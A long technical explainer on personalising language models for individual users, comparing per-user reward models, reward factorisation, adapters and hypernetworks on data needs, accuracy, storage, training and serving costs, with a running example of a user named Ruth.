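Training a separate model for each user typically takes thousands of data points, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

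That experiment used a large reward model in place of human judges, and the answer with the higher score always won. In one respect this resembles learning from a single person, but it is easier because the judgements were perfectly consistent. However, the models being trained were versions of GPT-3 with at most 3 billion weights, and they had to learn to score answers from scratch. A developer today can start from a reward model that already predicts general taste. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models didn't get past the threshold much sooner, but they warn that this contradicts other results at OpenAI and may be an artefact of their set-up.

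Other research on data size concerns pooled models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons added about 1.1% to accuracy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports gains of 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling on another data set and finds no consensus on how much data a good reward model needs. These figures measure how slowly a pooled model improves once it has plenty of data, so they are of little use for estimating the minimum for one person.

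The direct evidence on separate models is mixed. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, 1,000 pairs were enough for a useful model of a simulated user, but 35,000 weren't enough for a real annotator. Shenfeld and colleagues, using mostly simulated judgements, found that a separate model needed 25 times as much data as their own method, which uses 10 to 20 answers. That ratio suggests a few hundred pairs. "Thousands" is therefore a reasonable guess for a real person, but these experiments don't establish it. Methods that also use data from other users can need far fewer pairs. In *P-GenRM* (2026), accuracy stopped rising after three pairs per person.

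### Choosing better questions

All the figures so far are for pairs that were not chosen for how informative they would be. The system learns little from many of those pairs because it could already have predicted the answer. If it has learned that Ruth likes short answers, asking her to choose between a short and a long one is mostly wasted, but asking her to choose between two short answers that differ in tone would help. In principle, ten well-chosen questions with two possible answers each can distinguish 1,024 possibilities (2¹⁰), provided that the person never makes a mistake.

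USERALIGN, a method that Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, applies this idea to one question at a time. The language model first writes a varied pool of answers, usually 20. Software represents each answer as a list of numbers and assumes that the person's taste is a set of weights on those numbers. At the start, almost any set of weights is possible. The method then repeats these steps:

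1. Pick the answer that looks best under the current estimate of the person's taste.
2. Pick as its challenger the answer that could beat it by the widest margin under any set of weights still in play.
3. Ask the person to choose, and discard every set of weights that would have predicted the other choice.
4. Stop when no remaining set of weights gives a challenger a meaningful advantage.

The method is fast because it discards possibilities after a single choice. A version that allows for mistakes often hadn't finished after 199 comparisons. But if Ruth makes a mistake once in 20 choices on average, she has only a 60% chance of making ten choices without one, and a single mistake can eliminate her true taste. Pădurean and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume no mistakes in short sessions on a single task, where people usually have clear and stable preferences.

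In a test of USERALIGN, 960 people recruited online compared pairs of either food suggestions or images. Some role-played a character and others followed their own taste. Everyone then compared the answer the method selected for them with the model's default. Among people following their own taste, USERALIGN's food suggestion beat the default 79% of the time after 5 comparisons and 86% after 10. When the pairs were random instead of chosen by USERALIGN, the figures were 73% and 77%. For images after 20 comparisons, the figures were 82% with USERALIGN and 79% with random pairs, a difference well within the margin of error. USERALIGN's advantage over random pairs was clearer in the role-play, at 11 points for food after 10 comparisons and 8 or 9 for images after 20.

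Choosing questions carefully saves fewer comparisons when the pool of answers is small. Someone who answers consistently can find the best of 20 answers in 19 comparisons by comparing the winner so far with each remaining answer, and USERALIGN at its strictest setting also took about 19 on food questions. The saving was much larger in simulations with a pool of 1,000, where the selected answer beat the default 91% of the time after 10 comparisons and 97% after 20.

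USERALIGN carries nothing over from one question to the next, so Ruth would have to judge a new set of pairs for each question. Shenfeld and colleagues' method learns how much each of several shared scores matters to a person and reuses this for later questions. It selects the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain given the person's earlier judgements. In their simulations, 15 pairs selected this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. They also had 28 volunteers judge 15 pairs each, and the volunteers then preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The researchers didn't compare those answers with ones tailored to a different volunteer, so part of the gain may reflect tastes that most people share.

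### When preferences change

Old judgements help only while they still match what the person wants. Broad preferences seem to last fairly well. When Kirk and colleagues showed 530 PRISM participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though 47% chose to edit the text, mostly in small ways. Ruth's change of mind about bluntness is a small change of this kind, and it might not show up in a general statement of what she wants from an AI model.

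A developer can make a system adapt by giving older choices less weight. Suppose each new pair reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 2%. If Ruth had always chosen the blunter answer and now always chooses the gentler one, the new choices outweigh the old after about 35 pairs, however long her history is. But her weighted history never provides more information than about 99 equally weighted pairs, which is too few to detect a 60/40 preference reliably. If the system discounted old choices more slowly, it could detect weaker preferences, but it would also keep giving Ruth blunt answers for longer after she stopped wanting them.

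## Can other people's data reduce what each person must supply?

A separate model for Ruth has to learn from her choices both how answers can differ and which of those differences matter to her. A system can use other people's choices to learn how answers can differ before Ruth has judged any pairs, and then needs her choices only to learn which differences matter to her. How much this reduces the data she must supply depends on whether her preferences are based on the same kinds of differences as theirs.

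### Fitting a few weights instead of a model

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method personalisation via reward factorisation, or PReF. It assumes that every person's reward is a weighted sum of J functions that everybody shares:

reward of user i for answer y = λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(y)

A neural network computes the functions φ from the prompt and the answer, and only the weights λ are specific to user i. The difference between two rewards goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as before, so fitting a new person means finding the J weights that best predict that person's choices. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that is quick to compute. A penalty of β/2 times the sum of the squared weights stops a handful of choices from producing extreme weights.

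Suppose there are two shared functions, one for brevity and one for bluntness, and Ruth has already changed her mind about bluntness. She makes three choices. Each number is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score.

| Ruth's choice | Brevity | Bluntness |
|---|---|---|
| The shorter of two answers in the same tone | +1 | 0 |
| The gentler of two equally long answers | 0 | −1 |
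| A short, blunt answer over a long, gentle one | +1 | +1 |

With β at 0.5, the best-fitting weights are 1.10 for brevity and −0.26 for bluntness. The model now gives a 75% chance that she will pick the shorter of two answers in the same tone, but only a 57% chance that she will pick the gentler of two equally long ones. The second figure is lower because her third choice counts as weak evidence that she likes bluntness. If she picks the gentler of two equally long answers again, the weights become 1.20 and −0.65, and the chance that she will pick the gentler one next time rises to 66%.

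Ruling out luck takes about 20 clean pairs, even for an 80/20 preference, but four choices are enough to give the system a usable guess. Because the functions apply to every topic, the guess applies to all of them.

To learn the functions, a developer needs many people's judgements of the same pairs. These form a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair. Singular value decomposition finds a short list of numbers for each person and another for each pair, so that multiplying the lists together approximately reproduces the table. Training then refines the lists and the network that computes the functions. In real data sets, usually too few people have judged the same pairs. The participants in PRISM didn't judge the same answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate them, with 50 simulated participants judging each pair.

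PReF needs far less data than a separate model, and it also beat written instructions in a test with simulated users. In the simulated version of PRISM, its answers won 77% of comparisons with unpersonalised ones after a user had made 5 choices, and 80% after 10. When the model instead received instructions written by the real participants, its answers won 62%. But the test favoured PReF, because simulated participants both made the choices it learned from and judged the answers, while real people wrote the instructions.

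### How different must the other people be?

Adding people to the training data helps only if their preferences differ in ways the data doesn't already cover. Suppose everyone in the data cares about brevity and bluntness equally, so that one person's weights are 1 and 1 and another's are 2 and 2. Their choices depend only on the sum of the two functions. The system can't separate brevity from bluntness, no matter how many people with this taste are added or how many choices they make, so it can't represent Ruth, whose weights have opposite signs. Adding one person who cares about brevity but is indifferent to bluntness would, in principle, solve this, because the system could subtract that person's reward from someone else's to isolate bluntness.

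The same argument works for any number of functions. If rewards are weighted sums of J functions, the training data must include J people whose weights are linearly independent, meaning that nobody's weights can be produced by scaling and adding the others'. If it includes fewer, the training choices contain no information about at least one direction of taste, and a new person who cares only about that direction gets no help from anyone else's data. When the data includes J such people and enough choices to determine their rewards exactly, the system can mix those rewards to produce anyone's, so a new person has to supply only the J mixing weights.

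People's choices are noisy, so a system needs data from many people to learn each direction of taste, and it can miss rare tastes. A system that learns more functions can represent more kinds of people, but each new person then needs more weights. In the simulated PRISM data, with 40 choices per person, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six functions. With real annotators, the useful number seems to be even smaller. *One Adapts to Any* used two and found no noticeable gain from adding more. *PerSPL* also used two in its tests on real annotators, and its weights must add up to 1, so each person has only one free number. People surely differ in more than one or two ways, but these data sets may be too small or too noisy to show it.

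### Other ways to start from the population

Variational preference learning (VPL) trains on many users so that it doesn't have to fit anything to a new one. One network learns to summarise a person's pairs as a short list of hidden numbers, and a shared reward model learns to use that list when it scores answers. For a new user, the first network produces the list immediately from the available pairs. This works well with very little data. In a test by Shenfeld and colleagues on simulated users, VPL scored 78% after 5 answers, about the same as PReF's 77%. But it stopped improving at 80% after 10 answers, while PReF reached 85% after 20.

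Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, keeps PReF's weighted sum but trains the system to adapt quickly. It repeatedly takes a person from the training data and treats them as new. Starting from a common set of weights, it makes one small adjustment using a tenth of that person's choices, then tests the adjusted weights on the other nine tenths. It uses the errors to change the common starting weights and the shared functions so that the next small adjustment works better. Training also emphasizes the people whose choices the adjusted model predicts worst. For someone outside the training data, the method starts from the common weights and makes the same kind of adjustment.

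*P-GenRM* replaces the weights with text. Its reward model is a language model that reads a few of a person's past choices, writes a description of that person and a list of scoring criteria for the current question, and scores the answers. Because it writes new criteria for each question, it could in principle treat Ruth's own questions differently from those she asks for her colleagues. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, it predicted 60% of people's preferences with one past choice, 65% with two, and 73% with three.

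P-GenRM can also use scores from similar people. It sorts the descriptions into 50 groups, each with a prototype, or typical member, and assigns the new person to the nearest group. It then adds the average score from a few similar members to the average from the person's own criteria. This can mislead if those members differ from the person on something that matters. Suppose a gentle draft scores 8 on Ruth's own criteria and a blunt one scores 6. Her nearest neighbours share her taste for short, sourced answers but still like bluntness, so their average scores are 5 for the gentle draft and 8 for the blunt one. Adding the two sets of scores puts the blunt draft ahead, 14 to 13.

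The rise in accuracy from 60% to 73% came before any neighbours were added. Adding eight neighbours to 16 readings of the person's own choices raised accuracy from 73.9% to 75.9%, but 32 readings with no neighbours reached 75.6%. With 16 neighbours, accuracy fell to 72.6%. Neighbours' criteria alone did no better than a pooled reward model on Chatbot Arena and did worse on PRISM, at 58% against 63%. Other people's data helped mainly by teaching the model how to interpret choices.

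*PerSPL* supplements each person's few labelled pairs with answers that nobody has judged. It first learns a scoring function for each person from their labelled pairs and estimates the score above which that person would probably choose an answer. It then scores a large pool of other answers, labels the ones it can classify confidently as liked or disliked, and retrains on both the person's labels and the generated ones. This relies on centring the scores within each labelled pair, as described earlier. Without centring, the generated labels lowered accuracy for people in the training data by 3 to 7 percentage points.

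Even with this step, the invented labels added only 0 to 0.6 points for new people, compared with 0.5 to 1.8 for people in the training data. An invented label can't contain a fact about Ruth that the model didn't already have. If all the blunt answers in her labelled pairs were also short, the model would confuse the two traits when it labelled the pool, then train on those labels.

The next table compares these methods with a pooled model on real people's choices. Each row uses one paper's own pooled model, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The Meta Reward Modeling figures are for the version built on the same underlying model as the pooled model, and the P-GenRM figures leave out the similar users.

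| Method | Data | Supplied by each person | Pooled model, % correct | Personalised, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | PRISM | About 3 conversations | 64.2 | 64.0 |
| VPL | Reddit summaries | 50 pairs | 67.8 | 67.7 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | PRISM | About 3 conversations | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Reddit summaries | 50 pairs | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| P-GenRM | PRISM | 3 pairs | 63.3 | 65.3 |
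| P-GenRM | Chatbot Arena | 3 pairs | 67.2 | 72.7 |
| PerSPL | Reddit summaries | 50 pairs | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| PerSPL | Chatbot Arena | 12 pairs | 78.1 | 81.0 |

The gains are mostly small, and some may have nothing to do with the individual. PerSPL's 6-point gain on Reddit summaries is large partly because its pooled model was weak. The pooled model in *One Adapts to Any* scored almost 4 points higher on the same data set, though on different splits. P-GenRM was compared with an ordinary reward model that scores answers without reasoning about them first, so its 5-point gain on Chatbot Arena combines the benefits of reasoning and of knowing the person. Giving each method a different person's choices would separate the two. Most of the larger gains come from tests on simulated users, who follow the kind of rule that these methods assume.

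### Sharing most of an adapter

The same idea applies to adapters, which can hold millions of numbers for each person. In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a private adapter is specific to its user. Following the method of Tan and colleagues, they trained a separate adapter for each of 350 users across four tasks, including tagging films and writing titles for scholarly papers. At each place where an adapter changes the model, they found the 32 most common directions of change in one group of users. They then measured how much of the change in other users' adapters lay along those directions.

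They measured update energy, the sum of the squares of the changes. The 32 shared directions make up less than 1% of the possible directions. In the adapters of people whose data had not been used to choose those directions, the shared directions captured 54% to 68% of the energy, while random directions captured less than 1%.

Most of this overlap comes from training on the same task rather than from anything about the users. Sui and colleagues tested this by shuffling the training examples among made-up users and training an adapter for each. Directions taken from those adapters still captured 38% to 54% of the energy in real users' adapters. Keeping each person's examples together added 14 to 21 percentage points. Energy only measures size, so whatever makes one person distinctive could be in the third to a half that the shared directions missed.

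How much each direction helped also varied between requests. Differences between questions from the same person accounted for 83% of this variation for film tags and 61% for sorting news articles. A fixed private adapter can't adjust to these differences because it makes the same change for every question.

Sui and colleagues built a system called LINEUP around these findings. It works in three steps:

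1. The system learns a bank of 32 small adapters from many users. None of them belongs to a particular person.
2. A new person's history determines which of these are candidates, and the current question determines how to mix four of them.
3. Eight numbers, fitted to the person's history in ten training steps, control a further correction to the model's internal state.

The system trains only these eight numbers for a new person. A private adapter in the same experiments had 4.19 million.

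The tests used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and covered about 100 people for most tasks. The "no personalisation" model was trained on the task but had no information about the individual. Word overlap was measured with ROUGE-1, which compares the model's text with what the person wrote.

| Task | Measure | No personalisation | Retrieval | Private adapter | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging films | % correct | 47.0 | 55.2 | 61.9 | 64.5 |
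| Sorting news articles | % correct | 78.3 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 82.2 |
| Predicting product ratings | Average error (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| News headlines | Word overlap, % | 18.6 | 19.8 | 21.6 | 22.2 |
| Scholarly titles | Word overlap, % | 47.7 | 50.4 | 53.5 | 56.4 |
| Paraphrasing tweets | Word overlap, % | 52.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 59.4 |
| Abstracts | Word overlap, % | 36.7 | 38.1 | 41.2 | 43.5 |
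| Product reviews | Word overlap, % | 29.6 | 32.2 | 34.6 | 40.2 |
| Writing on a topic | Word overlap, % | 23.3 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

LINEUP did best on every task, leading private adapters slightly on headlines and clearly on product reviews. It also did better when each person had only one past item, sorting 80.6% of news articles correctly, compared with 79.3% for private adapters. The comparison with retrieval is less informative because the retrieval system added only one past item to the prompt, chosen by matching keywords, and Llama 2 is an old model. Even so, retrieval beat private adapters on news articles.

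On film tags, adding the eight numbers raised LINEUP's accuracy only from 63.4% to 64.5%. When the system chose candidates from the bank at random, ignoring the person's history, accuracy fell to 49.7%. Most of the personalisation therefore comes from the history, and the system needs that history, or a summary computed from it, for every request. The claim that eight numbers replace 4.19 million is correct about how many the system has to train, but misleading because it leaves out the history.

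Ruth's case also differs from these tests. The histories in them contain things that people wrote, tagged or rated, often hundreds of items each, and the right answer is whatever the person did. Ruth's preference pairs contain less information per item, and nobody has tested whether eight numbers would be enough to learn from them.

### People unlike the others

When a system knows little about someone, all these methods fall back on what other people like, which works well for typical people but poorly for unusual ones. *One Adapts to Any* reports accuracy for the 10% of PRISM users each method served worst. Meta Reward Modeling's accuracy for this group was 38%, worse than guessing, and its extra weight on hard-to-predict people had raised that figure by less than a percentage point.

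Some of that is chance. If a model were right 65% of the time for everybody and each person had ten test pairs, the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37%. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the method fails a particular kind of person or serves unusual people well, and only more test pairs per person could settle that.

In *P-GenRM*, small groups of users did about as well as large ones, which is somewhat reassuring. Its 50 groups of PRISM users had from 18 to 930 test samples each, and accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%. Averaging the groups equally gave 65.2%, almost the same as the average over all samples. However, the groups came from the model's own descriptions of people, and someone who fits none of them is still assigned to the nearest.

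PReF's shared functions may not cover everyone's tastes. They came from simulated users whose preferences varied on seven traits of an answer, including length, formality and humour. When volunteers tested PReF, some preferred the personalised answers almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that for some people, adjusting those traits wouldn't improve on the default answer. All the volunteers were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, so a broader group might have included more people whom the functions didn't fit.

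A short list of weights isn't necessarily easier for its owner to check than an adapter, because the weights have no fixed meaning. In the earlier example, Ruth's weights were 1.20 for brevity and −0.65 for bluntness. The system could instead have learned one function for brevity plus bluntness and another for brevity minus bluntness. Her weights would then be 0.275 and 0.925, and every prediction would be the same, but she couldn't tell from either number that the system predicts she dislikes blunt answers. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name the main directions in their functions by comparing the answers that scored highest and lowest on each. GPT-4 identified some of the traits behind the simulated users, such as formality and conciseness, but there were only seven traits to find. LINEUP's eight numbers are even harder to interpret. They adjust the model's internal state partway through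 its calculation instead of scoring answers, so Ruth would learn nothing about herself by reading them.

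## What does it cost to train, store and run a model for each person?

Training an adapter for one person takes seconds or minutes on a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI models, and the adapter's file is smaller than a short video. The costs become serious when a company repeats this for a million people, updates each adapter as preferences change, and answers everyone's requests on the same servers. The costs of initial training, retraining, storage and serving (running the model to answer requests) grow for different reasons, so a method that reduces one can leave the others unchanged.

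### The size of an adapter

In the LoRA formula given earlier, W′ = W + s · BA, the adapter consists of the two thin grids A and B. For an input x, the adapted part of the model computes:

output = Wx + s · B(Ax)

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where r is the rank. The correction takes r × (d_in + d_out) numbers.

The private adapters that Tan and colleagues trained for each user are a useful standard case. They named the method One PEFT Per User (OPPU), after parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the general term for training a small set of added weights. They used rank 8 on Llama 2, which has 7 billion weights in 32 layers, and adapted two grids in each layer. Both grids belong to attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier words in the text. The count is:

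- One grid of 4,096 by 4,096: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers
- One layer, with two such grids: 131,072 numbers
- All 32 layers: 4,194,304 numbers

Sui and colleagues give the size of a private adapter as 4.19 million numbers. At two bytes per number, it takes 8.4 MB per person, or 8.4 TB for a million people. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) gives 17 MB per user, which is what the same adapter would take at four bytes per number.

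Other configurations are much larger. *Aplaud* (2026) reports that adapting all seven grids in each layer takes more than 5 million numbers per person per layer. Seven grids at rank 8 would take only about 625,000 per layer in Llama 2, so most of the difference must come from another choice, probably a higher rank. Lowering the rank shrinks an adapter, but *PLUME* (2026) reports that it also significantly reduces OPPU's performance.

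The table compares these sizes at two bytes per number. The large adapter's size is calculated for 32 layers, and the user embedding is the mixture of ten shared components described earlier.

| Stored for each person | Numbers | Size | For a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of a 7-billion-weight model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 14,000 TB |
| Large adapter, seven grids per layer | 160 million | 320 MB | 320 TB |
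| OPPU adapter | 4.19 million | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| User embedding | 10 | 20 bytes | 20 MB |
| Written profile of 200 words | None | About 1.2 KB | 1.2 GB |

Full copies of the model for a million people would fill about 700 disk drives of 20 TB each. The OPPU adapters would fit on one drive, so adapters of that size cost little to store on disk. Keeping adapters in a GPU's much smaller memory is harder.

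### The first training run

Training time depends mainly on how much data the person has. Tan and colleagues trained 100 OPPU adapters one after another in 12 minutes to 12 hours, depending on the task, or about 7 seconds to 7 minutes each. The time grew in proportion to the number of past items. *Personalized Pieces* reports about 20 minutes per user on one GPU for predicting product ratings. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 20.4 seconds in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*.

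One machine would take 237 days to do a million training runs of 20.4 seconds each, or 38 years if each run took 20 minutes. A thousand machines would take about 6 hours or 14 days, respectively. A large company could afford either, but it would have to repeat the work whenever it retrained everyone's model.

These adapters learned from things people had written or tagged, whereas DPO processes two answers for every choice. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OPPU took 85 seconds to train for an author with 200 past papers. Ruth's 220 pairs contain 440 answers, so if they were of similar length, training would take three or four minutes on the same hardware.

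Cao and colleagues' system, TAP-PER, reduces training time and storage. It learns a prefix of eight tokens (32,768 numbers) for each person to represent their lasting preferences. A shared network then compares the current question with every item in the person's history, gives older items less weight, and computes a second prefix from the result. The system adds the two prefixes and places the combined prefix before the question. An adapter shared by all users helps the model respond to this prefix.

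The part trained for each person is 1/128 the size of an OPPU adapter. For someone with 200 past items, training it took 19 seconds for news headlines and 28 seconds for scholarly titles, compared with 76 and 85 seconds for OPPU. For film tags, training took about half as long as OPPU.

How much storage TAP-PER saves over OPPU depends on how many people use the system and how long their histories are. TAP-PER has about 205 million shared numbers, so OPPU takes less space with fewer than about 50 users. With 1,000 users, TAP-PER needs 5.7% as many numbers as OPPU. But TAP-PER also stores an 8 KB list of 4,096 numbers for every past item. For someone with 1,000 items, these lists take 8.2 MB, almost as much as an OPPU adapter.

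*Personalized Pieces* avoids training for new users. It trains adapters for 50 people who agree to share them and splits each adapter into pieces, one for each grid the adapter changes. For a new person, the software runs the model on their history, selects the pieces that best match the model's internal state at each point, and mixes them. It needs to store only which pieces it chose and in what proportions. This method used 38 times less storage and 7 times less computation than OPPU, and its accuracy on classification tasks averaged 99% of OPPU's. Cao and colleagues timed the assembly of the pieces at 5 seconds for headlines and 11 seconds for titles.

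### Retraining as preferences change

An adapter reflects a person's preferences at the time of training. If a company retrains it from scratch, the cost grows with the person's history, and old choices can outweigh new ones. If the company trains only on new data, the adapter may stop reflecting preferences that haven't changed.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, reduce this cost by training on only some of the new data. They divided each person's history into five periods and updated the adapter after each one. Before an update, the system gives every new item a score:

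score = −log(p_adapted / p_base) + α · log p_base

p_base is the probability that the base model gives to what the person wrote, and p_adapted is the probability with the current adapter. Both logarithms are averages per token, so length doesn't distort the comparison. The first term is high when the adapter makes the text less likely, which suggests a preference it hasn't learned. The second term lowers the score of text that even the base model finds improbable, because it may be garbled. Kim and Kim set α to 1 and trained on the 30% of items with the highest scores.

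Suppose Ruth's adapter learned from her old, blunt choices, and she now approves a gentle answer. The base model gives that answer an average log-probability of −1.0, and the adapted model gives it −1.4, so its score is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. For another blunt answer, the log-probabilities are −1.2 and −0.9, so the score is −0.3 − 1.2 = −1.5. The gentle answer ranks higher, so the update is more likely to include it.

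In tests on writing abstracts, a model trained on the 30% of the data that SPRInG selected produced text with a 32.4% word overlap with what the person wrote. The overlap was 31.2% after training on a random 30% and 30.0% after training on everything. On product reviews, the three figures were 31.3%, 31.2% and 30.9%. Much of the benefit therefore came from training on less data, and for reviews it hardly mattered which data. Training on only the latest period scored 31.9% on abstracts and 30.7% on reviews, about half a point below SPRInG's selection.

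SPRInG also keeps up to 50 items that the updated adapter still predicts poorly and retrieves them when they are relevant to a question. It then runs the model twice for each new token, once with the retrieved items and once without, and averages the two predictions. This raised word overlap on abstracts from 32.4% to 35.0%, a larger gain than the adapter alone provided over the base model, but each token took 1.65 times as long as with the base model. Running the second calculation only when the model's prediction is uncertain reduced this to 1.15 times but lowered overlap by about one point.

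Kim and Kim tested a sudden change by replacing one person's data with someone else's for two periods and then switching back. Word overlap stayed within 0.7 points of the level without the switch. But the score can't distinguish a lasting change from a passing one. If Ruth asked for gentle answers for only a week, the request would score as just as new to her adapter as a lasting change would.

### Serving many adapters at once

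To produce each token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore process many requests in a batch, so that they read the weights only once for the whole batch. This is impossible when each person has a private copy of the full model, because each person's request needs different weights.

Adapters preserve most of the advantage. In the formula above, Wx uses the same weights for everyone, so the server can calculate it for the whole batch, and only B(Ax) uses each person's weights. A company could instead add s · BA to W in advance, which removes the extra calculation, but the merged model would serve only one person.

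Punica and S-LoRA, two research systems from 2023, make these mixed batches efficient. Punica runs the small calculations for many adapters in one GPU operation instead of one per adapter. S-LoRA keeps all the adapters in the server's main memory and copies to the GPU only those needed for current requests. These adapters share a single pool of the GPU's remaining memory with the stored intermediate results of each conversation.

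The extra work depends on how many different adapters are in the batch and how large they are. With 32 requests from 32 people, the GPU reads 14 GB of shared weights and 32 OPPU adapters of 8.4 MB each for every new token. The adapters add 2% to the data read. Adapters of 320 MB would add 73%. If all 32 requests came from the same person, the GPU would need to read only one adapter.

Memory is the other constraint. A GPU with 80 GB has 66 GB left after loading the shared weights, enough for fewer than 8,000 OPPU adapters even with no space for conversations. With a million users, most adapters have to be stored elsewhere and copied to the GPU when needed. Copying from main memory at a realistic 25 GB per second takes 0.3 milliseconds for an 8.4 MB adapter and 13 milliseconds for a 320 MB one. Loading from disk is slower. Each adapter on the GPU also leaves less room for conversations, so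 the server has to use smaller batches.

In the hypernetwork study, Tan and colleagues measured the average time per request on a model with 7 billion weights:

| Personal information | Time per request (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| None, with one adapter shared by everybody | 30.5 |
| Private OPPU adapter | 35.8 |
| Adapter from a hypernetwork | 40.0 |
| Two items retrieved from the person's history | 44.6 |
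| Written profile | 66.9 |
| The person's full history | 461.8 |

An adapter was almost twice as fast as a profile, but many of these tasks needed only a category or a headline as output, so reading the prompt took up much of the time. The adapter's relative advantage shrinks as answers get longer. Cao and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B took 108 milliseconds to begin answering a 1,024-token prompt, then 29 milliseconds for each token it wrote. At those rates, a 200-token profile would add about 21 milliseconds to a 300-token answer that takes almost 9 seconds, a delay Ruth wouldn't notice.

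### Generating an adapter without training it

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Here, it takes information about a person and outputs their adapter. The developer trains the hypernetwork once, on many people, and can then use it for new people without further training.

The version in Tan, Zhang and colleagues' study, Profile-to-PEFT, works in four steps:

1. The base model summarises the person's history as text, and software adds two past items relevant to the current question.
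2. A separate model converts this text into a list of numbers.
3. The system adds a label for each place in the model where a correction should go.
4. The hypernetwork outputs A and B for each of those places.

During training, the system generates an adapter from a person's earlier behaviour and uses it to predict what the person did next. It then adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce the errors.

Generating an adapter took 0.57 seconds, compared with 20.4 seconds to train one. At that speed, one machine could generate a million adapters in less than a week. Training the hypernetwork took 27,167 seconds, or about seven and a half hours. Dividing that by the time saved per person gives a break-even point of about 1,370 people. The study reports 1,450, apparently because it compared against the fastest form of per-person training.

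The summary is readable text, so Ruth could delete "Be blunt" and get a new adapter within a second, without judging more pairs. But the retrieved items depend on her question, so the full method may have to generate another adapter for each request. With the summary alone, the adapter could stay the same between requests. In a test on people unlike those in the training data, leaving out the retrieved items lowered average classification accuracy from 58.1% to 56.2%.

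Despite the savings, generated adapters are not always as accurate as trained ones. On a random sample of users, generated adapters were slightly more accurate on average, at 58.0% against 56.8%. On news categories, however, trained adapters reached 78.1% and generated ones 71.6%. Trained adapters also predicted product ratings more accurately.

The limited memory of phones is a stronger reason to avoid training. A high-end phone has 12 to 16 GB for everything it runs, according to Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*. The weights of one recent phone-sized model take 3.2 GB even after compression, and training needs far more memory than answering a question. Their hypernetwork needs only the same kind of forward calculations that the model performs when it writes.

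To save space, the system uses the phone's existing language model to read examples of the person's writing. A small added adapter helps the model turn those examples into a list of numbers that describes the person. Small networks then convert this list into the personal adapter. Each network reduces the list to 16 numbers, which determine how to mix 16 patterns learned from other users.

For Gemma 3 1B, a model with 1 billion weights, the hypernetwork adds 14.1 million numbers and generates an adapter of 630,000 numbers. At two bytes per number, they take up about 28 MB and 1.3 MB respectively. The phone can delete the hypernetwork's added parts once it has made the adapter. Training the hypernetwork beforehand requires the most computation, taking several hours on 32 to 128 processors.

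Augenstein and colleagues compared word overlap on product reviews, using adapters of the same size. Adapters generated by a hypernetwork scored 34.1%, per-person training 33.3%, one shared adapter 33.1%, and examples in the prompt 32.6%. The generated adapters improved on the shared one for 77% of users, and per-person training for 60%. When the hypernetwork received another person's examples, the score fell to 31.9%, below the shared adapter's, so the method does use information about the individual. The comparison puts per-person training at a disadvantage because it had only eight examples and two training steps for each user. Those limits are realistic for a new phone user but not for someone with a long history.

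A hypernetwork also depends on training data from people similar to the user. Augenstein and colleagues expect it to serve an "iconoclastic" user poorly, and think that only training on that person's own data would help much. If they are right, the people with the most to gain from personalisation may still need that more expensive training.

### When does training cost less than sending a profile?

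Suppose training an adapter takes time T, and sending text about the person instead of using the adapter adds time c to each request. Training then breaks even after T/c requests. In the hypernetwork study, T is 20.4 seconds and c is 31 milliseconds for a profile, so the break-even point is about 660 requests. If the company retrained the adapter every month, the person would need to make 22 requests a day to reach it. Compared with sending the full history, training would break even after only 48 requests.

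Prompt caching can reduce the cost of including a person's profile as text in the prompt. When several prompts begin with the same words, a provider can save the model's intermediate results for that part, reuse them, and charge less for those tokens. The profile must come before the question and stay exactly the same. The provider keeps the results for only a limited time, so someone who asks ten questions in an hour saves more than someone who asks one a day.

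The next table shows how much these details matter. It uses round, illustrative prices, not any provider's actual charges: $2 an hour for a GPU, $1 per million input tokens, and $0.10 per million cached tokens. At these prices, training costs about 1 cent if it takes 20 seconds and 67 cents if it takes 20 minutes. Each figure in the table is the number of requests after which training is cheaper, assuming that an adapter adds nothing to the price of a request.

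| Text sent each time | 20-second training, no caching | 20-second training, caching | 20-minute training, no caching | 20-minute training, caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, like Ruth's profile | 1,100 | 11,000 | 67,000 | 670,000 |
| 500-token profile | 22 | 220 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| 10,000 tokens of history | 1 or 2 | 11 | 67 | 670 |

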